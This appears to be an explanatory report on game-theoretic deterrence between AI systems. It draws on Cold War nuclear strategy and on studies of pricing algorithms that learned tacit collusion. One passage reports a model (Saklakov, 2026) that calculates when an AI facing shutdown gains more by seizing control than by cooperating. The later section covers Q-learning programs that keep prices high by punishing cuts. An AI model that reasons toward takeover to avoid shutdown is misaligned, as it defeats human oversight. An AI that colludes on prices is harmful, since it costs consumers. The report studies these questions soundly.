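# Nash equilibrium and mutual deterrence between AI systems, and when deterrence fails

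## What deterrence between AI systems would require

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a penalty that outweighs its benefit. The theory developed during the Cold War, when economists and strategists tried to explain how two states that could destroy each other might avoid doing so. Some people now apply the same reasoning to AI systems, meaning programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. These include the language models that companies sell today and hypothetical systems that could run a business or an army without help. Different developers build these systems for different purposes, and two systems may compete for the same money, computing power or control of a network. One proposed reason they would not fight is that each could punish the other for attacking.

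The strongest version of the argument for deterrence assumes that several AI systems exist, that each could gravely harm the others even after being attacked first, and that each can work this out. An attacker would then lose more than it could gain, so each system would do best by leaving the others alone as long as they did the same. The systems would not need to be kind, share goals or obey a common authority. Peace would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no system could gain by breaking it, given the others' strategies.

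If mutual deterrence could keep peace among AI systems, they would not need good goals to avoid fighting one another. This is appealing because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a powerful AI system has good goals, though peace among the systems could still be bad for people. But the argument for deterrence rests on many assumptions, and some are easy to miss until one writes down the numbers.

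### Games and equilibria

Zagare's *Game Theory*, an introduction for students of security studies, defines a game as any situation whose outcome depends on the choices of two or more decision-makers, called players. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation a player might meet, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. Payoffs need not represent feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that many theorists use "utility" for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable, so a bee, a firm or a country can be a player. A program can be a player too. On this usage, saying that an AI system "values" computing power or "believes" that a rival will retaliate is a claim about the pattern of its choices.

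A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash set out the idea in two early papers. The second, *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), assumes that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", an assumption that suits rivals with no court or police above them.

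The definition of an equilibrium does not require it to be good for anyone. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, and both go to prison for longer than if they had kept silent. Zagare uses the same game to describe two states that would both be better off without an arms race. In the version below, two AI systems, A and B, each choose between keeping the peace and cheating. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

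| | B keeps the peace | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B does not cheat, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by not cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by not cheating. A does better by cheating in either case, and so does B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to cheat and get 1 each. Both would prefer that neither cheat, which would give each of them 3, but neither can bring that about alone. An agreement not to cheat does not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

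In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. These payoffs come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems.

| | B gives way | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. This gives two equilibria, one in which A gives way and one in which B does, and the table doesn't determine which one the players will reach. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random and drives on one time in ten, so both drive on and crash in one meeting out of a hundred. Clifton notes that they can also crash without any randomness, when each acts on the equilibrium that favours itself.

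The ability to do great harm is not enough to make mutual restraint stable. In Chicken, both players face terrible harm if they crash, but both giving way is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by driving on. Increasing the harm of a crash from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change that. It makes crashes rarer in the equilibrium where both players randomize, and it makes each player more willing to give way to one that seems sure to drive on. For mutual restraint to be stable, the harm has to follow an attack and not occur otherwise.

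Clifton separates two reasons a player might cheat: greed, the gain from cheating a peaceful partner, and fear, the gain from cheating when the partner is going to cheat anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed is worth 2 and fear is worth 1. A threat of retaliation deters cheating motivated by greed, but it does much less about fear. It can even increase fear, because a rival may expect the weapons meant to deter it to be used against it.

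### How likely punishment has to be

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker if nobody punishes it and −50 if somebody does, and that continued peace is worth 2. Call the chance of punishment p. An attack is then worth, on average,

10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p.

The attacker holds back only if this is no more than 2, so p must be at least 8/60, or about 13 per cent. This low threshold explains much of the appeal of deterrence, since a heavy punishment can be enough even when it is unlikely.

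The p in this calculation, however, is the attacker's estimate. An attacker that puts the chance at 10 per cent expects 4 from attacking and 2 from peace, so it attacks. If the true chance was 90 per cent, it will lose 44 on average, but it learns this only after attacking. The defender may have done everything right except make the true chance clear to the attacker.

Heavier punishment lowers the chance of punishment needed to deter an attack, though with diminishing effect. Doubling the loss to 100 reduces the required chance from 13 per cent to about 7. Improving the peace can do more. If peace is worth 8 instead of 2, a chance of a little over 3 per cent is enough. A worse peace quickly raises the required chance. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side will strike first and inflict a loss of 50. Peace is now worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 50, or −8.4, and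 the chance of punishment has to reach about 31 per cent before the attacker holds back. Thomas Hobbes saw this problem in the seventeenth century. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's retelling, even if neither side is wicked, each has a reason to hit first if it thinks the other might cheat, and each can see that the other has the same reason.

The chance of punishment also depends on whether the victim can still retaliate after being attacked, which strategists call a second-strike capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the size of prize at which a first strike breaks even: (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. If D is 50 and I is zero, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the victim breaks even for a prize of about 5.6. The prize must be worth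 50 if the chance is 50%, and 450 if it is 10%. Even a very large arsenal therefore deters very little if the rival can probably destroy it first.

The same paper argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence lacks this safeguard entirely, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it no means to retaliate. How far this argument applies to existing AI systems depends on how complete one system's lead would be, since a small advantage in attack would not remove the other's ability to retaliate.

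### Threats that are part of an equilibrium and still empty

So far this report has treated punishment as a matter of chance, but usually someone has to choose to carry it out after the attack, when the harm it was meant to prevent has already happened.

In a game with two moves, player A first either attacks or holds back. If A attacks, player B sees it and either retaliates or yields. If A holds back, each player gets a payoff of 2. If A attacks and B yields, A gets 10 and B gets −10. If B retaliates, both get −50.

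In one Nash equilibrium, A holds back because B plans to retaliate against any attack. A cannot gain by attacking, since retaliation would leave it with −50, and B cannot gain by changing its plan, since it never has to carry the plan out. This deterrence rests on a threat that B would not carry out. If A attacked, B would get −10 by yielding and −50 by retaliating, so it would yield. A can foresee this, so it attacks and gets 10. That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only believable one.

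The definition of Nash equilibrium misses the problem because it tests plans only along the path that play follows. A threat that would be foolish to carry out can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, as long as nobody challenges it. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' plans are best replies to each other at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. In a game like this one, where each player sees every earlier move, such an equilibrium can be found by backward induction, which means working out what the last mover would do, then what the previous mover would do given that, and so on back to the start.

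Zagare applies this test to the classical theory of nuclear deterrence, which assumed that states are rational and that war is the worst outcome for everyone. Under these assumptions, a state facing a demand will give in, because anything is better than war. Its rival knows this and makes the demand, so deterrence fails under the theory's own assumptions. Deterrence can succeed if the defender instead prefers fighting to giving in. In the game above, retaliation becomes credible if B would lose 60 instead of 10 by yielding, as it might if the attack threatened everything B has. Even then, deterrence fails against an attacker that prefers war to the status quo, so Zagare treats a credible threat as necessary but not sufficient. A defender that would rather give in than fight needs another way to make its threat believable, such as a device that removes its power to back down.

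Promises can also lack credibility, though this gets less attention. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives students a crisis game in which one side decides whether to escalate and the other sees that choice before making its own. Each side gets 0 if both hold back, 1 for victory, −1 for backing down and −5 if both escalate. The second side cannot credibly threaten to meet escalation with escalation, since it would rather lose 1 than 5. But it cannot credibly promise to answer restraint with restraint either, because once the first side has held back, the second gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. The first side therefore gains nothing from restraint, so it escalates. A deterrent threat always implies a promise not to attack if the other side doesn't, and that promise has to be credible too.

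### When the same systems meet again

Repetition can make both halves believable. Suppose the two systems play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first table round after round, with no known last round. Each cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy permanent retaliation, or a grim trigger.

Whether the rule keeps the peace depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values the next round relative to this one. Write it as δ. Unbroken peace is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when

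3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. At 0.4 cheating pays, by about 5.7 to 5. At 0.9 peace is worth 30 and cheating 14.

This threat also passes Selten's test. Once the peace has broken down and each system expects the other to cheat, a system gets 1 by cheating and 0 otherwise, so carrying out the punishment is in its own interest. This improves on the two-move game, where retaliation was ruinous for both.

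The discount factor reflects both a system's patience and its chance of still operating in the next round. A system that values the next round at 0.9 of this one, but has only an even chance of still operating then, has an effective discount factor of 0.45, which is low enough that it cheats. AI developers often replace their models, so this case is plausible unless the goals that matter pass from one model to the next. Deterrence is even weaker when both systems know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both cheat. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they cheat there too, and by backward induction they cheat in every round.

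The victim must also be able to tell that somebody cheated, and who. If it can tell only half the time, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. When retaliation is permanent, a single false alarm ends peace for good, so if one round in a hundred produces a false alarm, peace lasts about a hundred rounds on average. Punishing for only two rounds would let peace resume after a false alarm, but it deters less and raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.62.

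These sums illustrate the folk theorem, a general result about repeated games. It holds that if players are patient enough and can observe one another well enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Peace is one such pattern, and so is an arrangement in which the weaker system gives tribute to the stronger one forever. Endless cheating is also an equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.9, a system that expects its rival always to cheat gets 10 by cheating from the start and 9 by trying peace first. The theorem therefore supports the claim that peace can be stable, but it gives no reason to expect that AI systems would reach it.

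Deterrence through repeated play also depends on there always being another round. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, reads the Cold War as a Prisoner's Dilemma that became stable through repetition, and argues that the present race between AI companies and between the United States and China looks more like Chicken, where one crash can end everything. A far-sighted player has the most to lose if peace breaks down, but it also has the most to gain from removing a rival for good, so patience can favour attack when such an attack is possible. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that people have a 1 per cent chance of switching off at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying cooperative is worth about 50 steps' reward to the system. Seizing control ends the danger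 and is worth 99 steps' reward, minus any losses from the takeover, so it is the better choice unless those losses exceed about 49 steps' reward. For a less patient system, with a discount factor of 0.5, it is never the better choice. Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the risk of failure, the strongest deterrent. He also models only a conflict between an AI system and people, leaving other AI systems for later work, but the same reasoning would apply to a rival system that might strike one day.

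### Seven conditions

Peace by mutual threat, then, depends on a good deal more than the power to do harm:

1. **The target values something that others can take away.** Without this there is no −50 in its calculation. Destroying one copy of a program may cost it little if other copies are running elsewhere, and Kluth doubts that AI models share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.
2. **The target foresees the punishment.** What counts is its own estimate of the chance, and an estimate of 10 per cent where 13 is needed is enough to start a war.
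3. **The threat is credible.** When the moment comes, the defender must prefer retaliating to yielding, or be unable to yield.
4. **Retaliation survives the attack.**
5. **The victim can identify the attacker.** An attacker that can pass for someone else, or for an accident, faces a smaller p.
6. **Restraint is rewarded.** Peace has to be worth having, and a system that holds back must have reason to think that the others will too.
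7. **There is time to correct errors.** Players slip, and they misread one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people need practice to reach the equilibrium of even a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can practise a game that ends at the first mistake.

Writers on deterrence often fold several of these conditions into the statement that the players are "rational", but the technical meaning requires much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines a rational player as one that can rank outcomes, work out which actions tend to lead to which outcomes, and choose what serves it best given what the others do. Zagare adds that such a player may be "woefully misinformed about the world". A rational system may therefore not care about its own survival, may misjudge the chance of punishment because it lacks good information or the computing power to use it, and may be impatient. People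 who say that a rational AI system would never start a ruinous war usually assume the first two conditions, and often also assume that each system knows the others to be rational.

Deterrence depends on whether the victim can still retaliate after an attack, whether it can trace the attack, and how much time there is to reconsider. The weapons and the surroundings determine these conditions, however rational the players are. Rationality can even destroy the credibility of a threat, as in the two-move game, where the defender yields because it is rational. Clifton cautions that AI systems may not fit this model, since training can leave them with rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. Such a system might retaliate where a rational one would yield, which would make it better at deterring attacks, but it might also retaliate against the wrong target.

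## Nuclear deterrence between states, and wars it did not prevent

The main example behind the idea that AI systems could deter one another is the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country could destroy the other, and they never fought a full-scale war. American strategists worked out why such a stand-off might hold and what could break it. Much of their reasoning concerns bombers, warning systems and chains of command, because these determine whether a threat of retaliation is real.

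### Weapons that survive the first blow

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) compares two nuclear rivals to gunfighters in the Old West. Either can kill the other, but the one who draws first lives, so each has the reason to strike first that Hobbes described. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. Equal arsenals can therefore be unstable, because the stand-off is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's means of retaliation.

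This changes how strategists count weapons. Schelling reckons that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. It also changes what is worth defending. An air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb offers little reassurance, but one that saved a large share of the bombers could guarantee devastating retaliation. On this reasoning, a weapon that can hurt only people is defensive because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, while a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles on the ground tempts its owner to do so. Both superpowers later hid missiles in submarines and buried others in concrete silos.

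A country that plans no surprise attack also has to let its rival see that it plans none. The American "open skies" proposal of 1955 would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. Schelling defends the idea by arguing that a rival left guessing may strike first to forestall an attack that nobody was planning.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

A state whose arsenal survives an attack can retaliate, but that does not make retaliation sensible. An American president might have used nuclear weapons in response to the destruction of New York, but it was much harder to believe that he would use them over West Berlin, knowing that the Soviet Union would then destroy New York. The defender in the previous section's two-move game yields for the same reason.

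Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of war. The defender takes a step, such as fighting a small war or putting its forces on alert, after which a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread order might put events beyond everyone's control. The threat is "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe him, but the other has reason to row if he starts rocking the boat.

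The payoffs of the two-move game show why this can work. Peace is worth 2 to each side, a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and −10 to a defender that yields, and war costs each side 50. Suppose that the defender can start a process with a 20 per cent chance of war before the attacker has time to withdraw, and that the same risk returns in every further round until it does. If the attacker then withdraws and restores the peace, the defender can expect

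0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 50 = −8.4,

which is better than the −10 it gets by yielding, so starting the process is worthwhile. The attacker can get 2 by leaving. By staying for another round it gets at most 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so it leaves. Looking ahead, it can expect −8.4 from attacking and 2 from holding back, and it holds back. With these numbers the method works for risks between about 13 and 23 per cent. Below that range the attacker may do better to stay, and above it the defender would rather yield.

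The calculation assumes that the defender cannot stop the process. If the defender can, the attacker may wait for the defender to lose its nerve, and the outcome depends on which side gives in first. Schelling imagines the extreme case as a sealed box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. The box is a precursor of the automated retaliation systems discussed later.

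Schelling also distinguishes between keeping a rival from starting something and making it act or stop. A driver who parks across a road deters the next car, because the other driver must decide whether to crash. A driver who wants a parked car to move has to arrange a crash that will happen unless the car moves. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he named the second kind of threat compellence. It is usually harder than deterrence, and it often requires inflicting harm or risk until the other side complies.

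These threats work only while the danger is real. A 1 per cent weekly risk of war adds up to about 41 per cent over a year, so a country that relies on such risks often enough should expect to end up in the war it was trying to prevent.

### When self-protection frightens a rival

Steps that one side takes for its own safety can make the other side less safe, a problem strategists call the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis traces it to the lack of any ruler above states, which permits wars and makes it hard even for states content with the status quo to reach their goals. A government also cannot bind its successors, so a neighbour that trusts the present one may still arm against the next. Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

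Schelling had shown how two perfectly rational sides could fall into this trap. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could multiply as each side came to fear the other's fear. In the version in his book, each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but gives more false alarms, any of which could lead its owner to attack by mistake. Each side weighs the danger to itself but ignores the danger its false alarms create for the other, so both choose more sensitive systems than would be best for them jointly.

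The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical warning systems, both would be safest with none, unless surprise is so valuable that a lack of warning would invite attack. An agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to police, because a system's sensitivity depends largely on how long its owner will wait to be sure an attack is real, and an inspector cannot see that.

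Misperception adds a separate danger. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) compares the deterrence and spiral models of how wars begin. In both, a teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, a government wrongly expects its policy to make a rival comply. In the deterrence model, it makes concessions to an aggressor, which takes them for weakness. In the spiral model, it threatens a state that is mainly afraid, and that state arms in reply. A policy that works in one case makes the other worse, and a government often cannot tell which kind of rival it faces. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* adds that the security dilemma can also cause a spiral when a state knows its precautions threaten others but takes them anyway. Better information would not stop that kind of spiral.

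### Three attacks that threats did not prevent

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, before anyone had nuclear weapons, but the attack is a clear case of a state striking a rival it did not expect to beat in a long war. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned his prime minister the year before that he could promise success for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. The United States had kept its fleet in Hawaii since 1940 as a warning. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of Japan's oil. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China before they would sell it more.

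An imperial conference on 6 September resolved to prepare for war if the talks failed, and another on 1 December approved going to war. Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might die during one. Tojo, then war minister, argued that leaving China would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. His argument fits a pattern that Jervis (1988) describes, in which states fight because they expect small losses to lead to larger ones.

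Restraint offered Japan no reward. In the previous section's calculation, a 13 per cent chance of punishment was enough to deter an attacker that valued peace at 2. If the attacker values peace at −45, the chance has to reach about 92 per cent. By making peace worse for Japan, the embargo weakened the deterrent effect of the fleet. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil or officials below him turned a partial restriction into a total one. If the officials did it, Japan was responding to a harsher policy than the president had chosen.

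Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to regain land they had lost in 1967, although most outside observers believed that Israel already had nuclear weapons. Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal and at first stayed within a narrow strip that its anti-aircraft missiles could cover, while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Neither opening attack aimed at Israel's main cities. President Sadat could reasonably judge that Israel would not use nuclear weapons over the loss of some desert, because such a response would have been grossly disproportionate.

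Deterrence failed here because Israel's nuclear threat was not credible against a limited war, though it may have deterred an attempt to destroy the country. Confidence that neither side will use its worst weapons can make smaller attacks safer, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Some historians think the bomb kept Arab aims limited. Others point out that Egypt's army was too weak to go further anyway, and that it lost some 250 tanks in a day when it tried to advance beyond its missile cover on 14 October.

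Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, although Britain had nuclear weapons and a much stronger navy. Nobody expected Britain to use nuclear weapons over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, so deterrence depended on whether Argentina expected it to send ships. Two British decisions in 1981 suggested that it might not. Britain announced that it would withdraw the *Endurance*, its only naval vessel regularly in the area, and a new nationality law denied many islanders full citizenship. The junta concluded that Britain would protest and then negotiate.

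Britain was willing to fight, but the junta did not foresee this, and deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. Once Argentine troops had landed, Britain had to make them leave, and compellence of this kind is harder than deterrence. The British fleet sailed on 5 April, Argentina did not withdraw, and about 900 people died before the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Historians dispute how much a clearer warning would have helped. The junta was facing economic trouble and protests at home, and a quarrel over the island of South Georgia in March brought its plans forward.

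### Two near-accidents

Governments chose war in the three attacks, but neither Washington nor Moscow had made such a decision on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. That day, American destroyers hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the submarine's officers apparently never received the message. The crew were exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, and they had a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. He calmed down after talking to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

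Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing. Other Soviet submariners doubted Orlov's story, and Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired near it. In all of these accounts, the danger came from something neither government had chosen. Schelling's shared risk was present, but the officers dropping the charges did not know about the torpedo, so that risk could not make them more careful.

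On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

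Petrov could not launch anything himself. Historians who doubt that he averted a war note that his superiors would probably have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing. Others reply that a confirmed warning would have reached frightened leaders with little time to check it. The system had failed as Schelling's analysis of warning systems predicts, and there was hardly any time to correct the error.

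### Deterrence or luck

Some scholars, including Kenneth Waltz, credit nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers at peace, because even a reckless leader can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. John Mueller argued that the memory of two world wars and satisfaction with the post-war order would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Others emphasize luck, citing cases such as the Soviet submarine B-59, where the peace might have ended if a different officer had been aboard or the day had gone worse.

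At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since then. This record is good evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year, which would leave only about a 2 per cent chance of such a long peace. It is much less useful for distinguishing between smaller risks. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 46 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower by about two to one, even though the higher implies a war every century on average and the lower a war every thousand years. Schelling made the same point about a single crisis. A country that gets through one safely learns little about how dangerous it was, just as someone who survives one game of Russian roulette has not learned that the game is safe.

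Even if the risk were known to be low, that would not show that threats had lowered it. The Soviet Union may never have wanted to invade Western Europe, in which case NATO's threats did not prevent an invasion. Leaders are unreliable judges of whether deterrence worked, because a government that makes a threat and sees no attack will readily believe that the threat succeeded. Jervis examines the common error of overestimating one's influence on other decision-makers, according to a review published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The nature of the rivalry is also open to dispute. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War, which surprised readers who had learned the idea from him.

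Deterrence and luck are also less separate than the dispute suggests. Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for a way out of the Cuban crisis because they feared war, and they feared an accidental war as much as a deliberate one. That supports Schelling's account of how shared risk restrains leaders. But if the accident had happened, the same shared risk would have led to war. Deterrence has its strongest record against deliberate, all-out attack, which no nuclear state has launched against another. Nuclear states have fought each other on a smaller scale, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999.

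### What AI systems may lack

Nuclear deterrence benefited from conditions that had little to do with anyone's reasoning, such as fixed territory. As Schelling remarks, Chicago cannot be hidden or moved, so the Soviet Union always had something to threaten. Borders also gave both sides a rough idea of what would count as an attack. A program can run as many copies in many places, which would help it retaliate after a first strike but leave its rivals with less to threaten. Schelling's stable balance needs weapons that are safe from attack and cities that are exposed to it, and copying could protect an AI system's equivalents of both. This protection is limited, because the largest systems need data centres that cannot move. Still, two AI systems on a shared network would have no obvious border between them, and one could mistake routine probing for the start of an attack.

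The Cold War also had two main players, and each could usually tell where a missile had come from. Schelling points out that a third party makes it harder for two rivals to relax their alert systems, since each must still guard against the newcomer. He cites Arthur Lee Burns on a worse possibility, in which a third party starts a war between two others through an attack of unclear origin. Nuclear weapons are so hard to build that few states could have tried this. If many AI systems can attack through computer networks and disguise the source, the opportunity would be far more common, and a victim might retaliate against the wrong system.

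Analysts worry most about speed. Petrov had minutes to decide, and the Cuban crisis lasted long enough for Washington and Moscow to exchange letters. Kluth concludes from the Cold War that AI should move no faster than human speed and that a person should always be involved in the decisions. Some military writers fear "flash wars", in which automated systems react to one another before people can intervene. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that nobody had properly tested this fear, and that algorithms that reduce uncertainty in a crisis could support deterrence.

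CSIS ran two wargames in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a nuclear state whose rival was threatening its ally. The organisers had secretly scripted the rival to escalate in each of three rounds. One group learned how far the rival had built AI into its military and intelligence work, and the other did not. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' strategies did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group chose options of more than one kind.

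The groups did talk about the crisis differently. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities wanted more diplomatic contact to find out. Some who did know worried that the rival's automated warning systems would misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for war. CSIS thinks such a mistake is unlikely, because wars are rare in the data these systems learn from, and because no senior leader would let an algorithm make every decision in a crisis.

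With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. The players were experienced people facing a rival that used AI, and they had time to discuss each move and looked for ways to slow the crisis down. The result is somewhat reassuring about states that keep people in charge, but it provides little evidence about a crisis in which AI systems choose the moves on both sides.

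## Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

In some markets, competing sellers already let software set their prices. A seller that undercuts a rival takes some of its customers, and the rival can retaliate by cutting its own price. If each seller expects this, both may keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would collude this way. Nobody told the programs to cooperate or retaliate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

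### The programs and their market

Each program used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. The program kept a table with a row for every possible situation and a column for every possible price. Each entry estimated the total profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted. After each round, the program updated only the entry it had just used. In the main experiment, the new entry was 0.85 times the old one plus 0.15 times a fresh estimate. That estimate was the round's profit plus 0.95 times the highest entry in the row for the next situation. The program usually charged the price with the highest entry in the current row, but it sometimes picked a price at random to learn about prices it would otherwise never try. It picked at random every time at first, and about 2 per cent of the time after a million rounds.

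The market had two firms selling similar products that cost 1 each to make. A firm could choose among 15 prices, and it remembered only the two prices from the round before, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be for both to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The market's demand formula gives these results for 100 potential customers per round:

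| Price both firms charge | Profit of each firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (one-round equilibrium) | 22 | 6 |
| 1.78 (a common result of learning) | 32 | 17 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 34 | 27 |

The firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both charge 1.92, either can raise its profit for a round from 34 to 41 by cutting its price to about 1.66, which reduces the other's profit to 20.

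Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted between about 400,000 and several million rounds. The programs ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and 85 per cent in the main experiment.

The programs might have kept prices high because they had not discovered that undercutting pays, rather than because they were deterred. To test this, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that deterrence needs. Programs without memory, which could not respond to a price cut, made little extra profit. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, the extra profit fell to 16 per cent, and rounding to the available prices could account for most of that. Permanent retaliation would need a discount factor of about 0.4 to deter price cuts in this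 market, so the result roughly fits the theory of repeated games. At still lower discount factors the extra profit rose slightly, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing the discount factor also disturbed how the programs learned.

### A forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow the strategies they had learned. In sessions where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program cut its price in the next round by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. The program that had been forced to cut also charged a low price in that round, on average just above its rival's. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds.

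Under the demand formula, cutting the price from 1.78 to 1.60 raises a firm's profit from about 32 to 36 for one round. In the next round, with both prices near 1.54, each firm earns about 25, so the first round of punishment costs the cheater more than it gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues found that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and lowered the cheater's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

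The programs learned to retaliate only temporarily. Permanent retaliation would have trapped both in a price war as soon as one of them cut its price by chance while experimenting. Retaliating at 1.54 also sacrificed little profit, because that price is close to the most profitable reply to a rival that stays at 1.60. A firm that expects the cut to last would want to respond similarly even if it had no interest in deterrence.

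In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's in the situations that arose during play. Very few pairs passed Selten's stricter test of subgame perfection.

### Punishment or incomplete learning

Other economists doubt that the programs learned to deter each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adopts this dispute's distinction between genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, and spurious collusion, which occurs when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. It explains how Q-learning firms get stuck at high prices and classes this collusion as spurious.

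A Q-learning program learns only about the price it has just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that traced high prices to this feature. When short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for the prices they had not charged, competition returned. Abada and Lambin attributed the high prices to too little experimentation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed how high prices can arise without any punishment. Two programs that seldom experiment tend to change their prices together, so each mostly charges a high price when its rival does too, and it overestimates how profitable high prices are.

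Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in the Asker study explored mechanically, while their own explored at random and learned genuine collusion. They also argued that after a small forced price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price, which would be odd if they were only gradually returning to their earlier prices.

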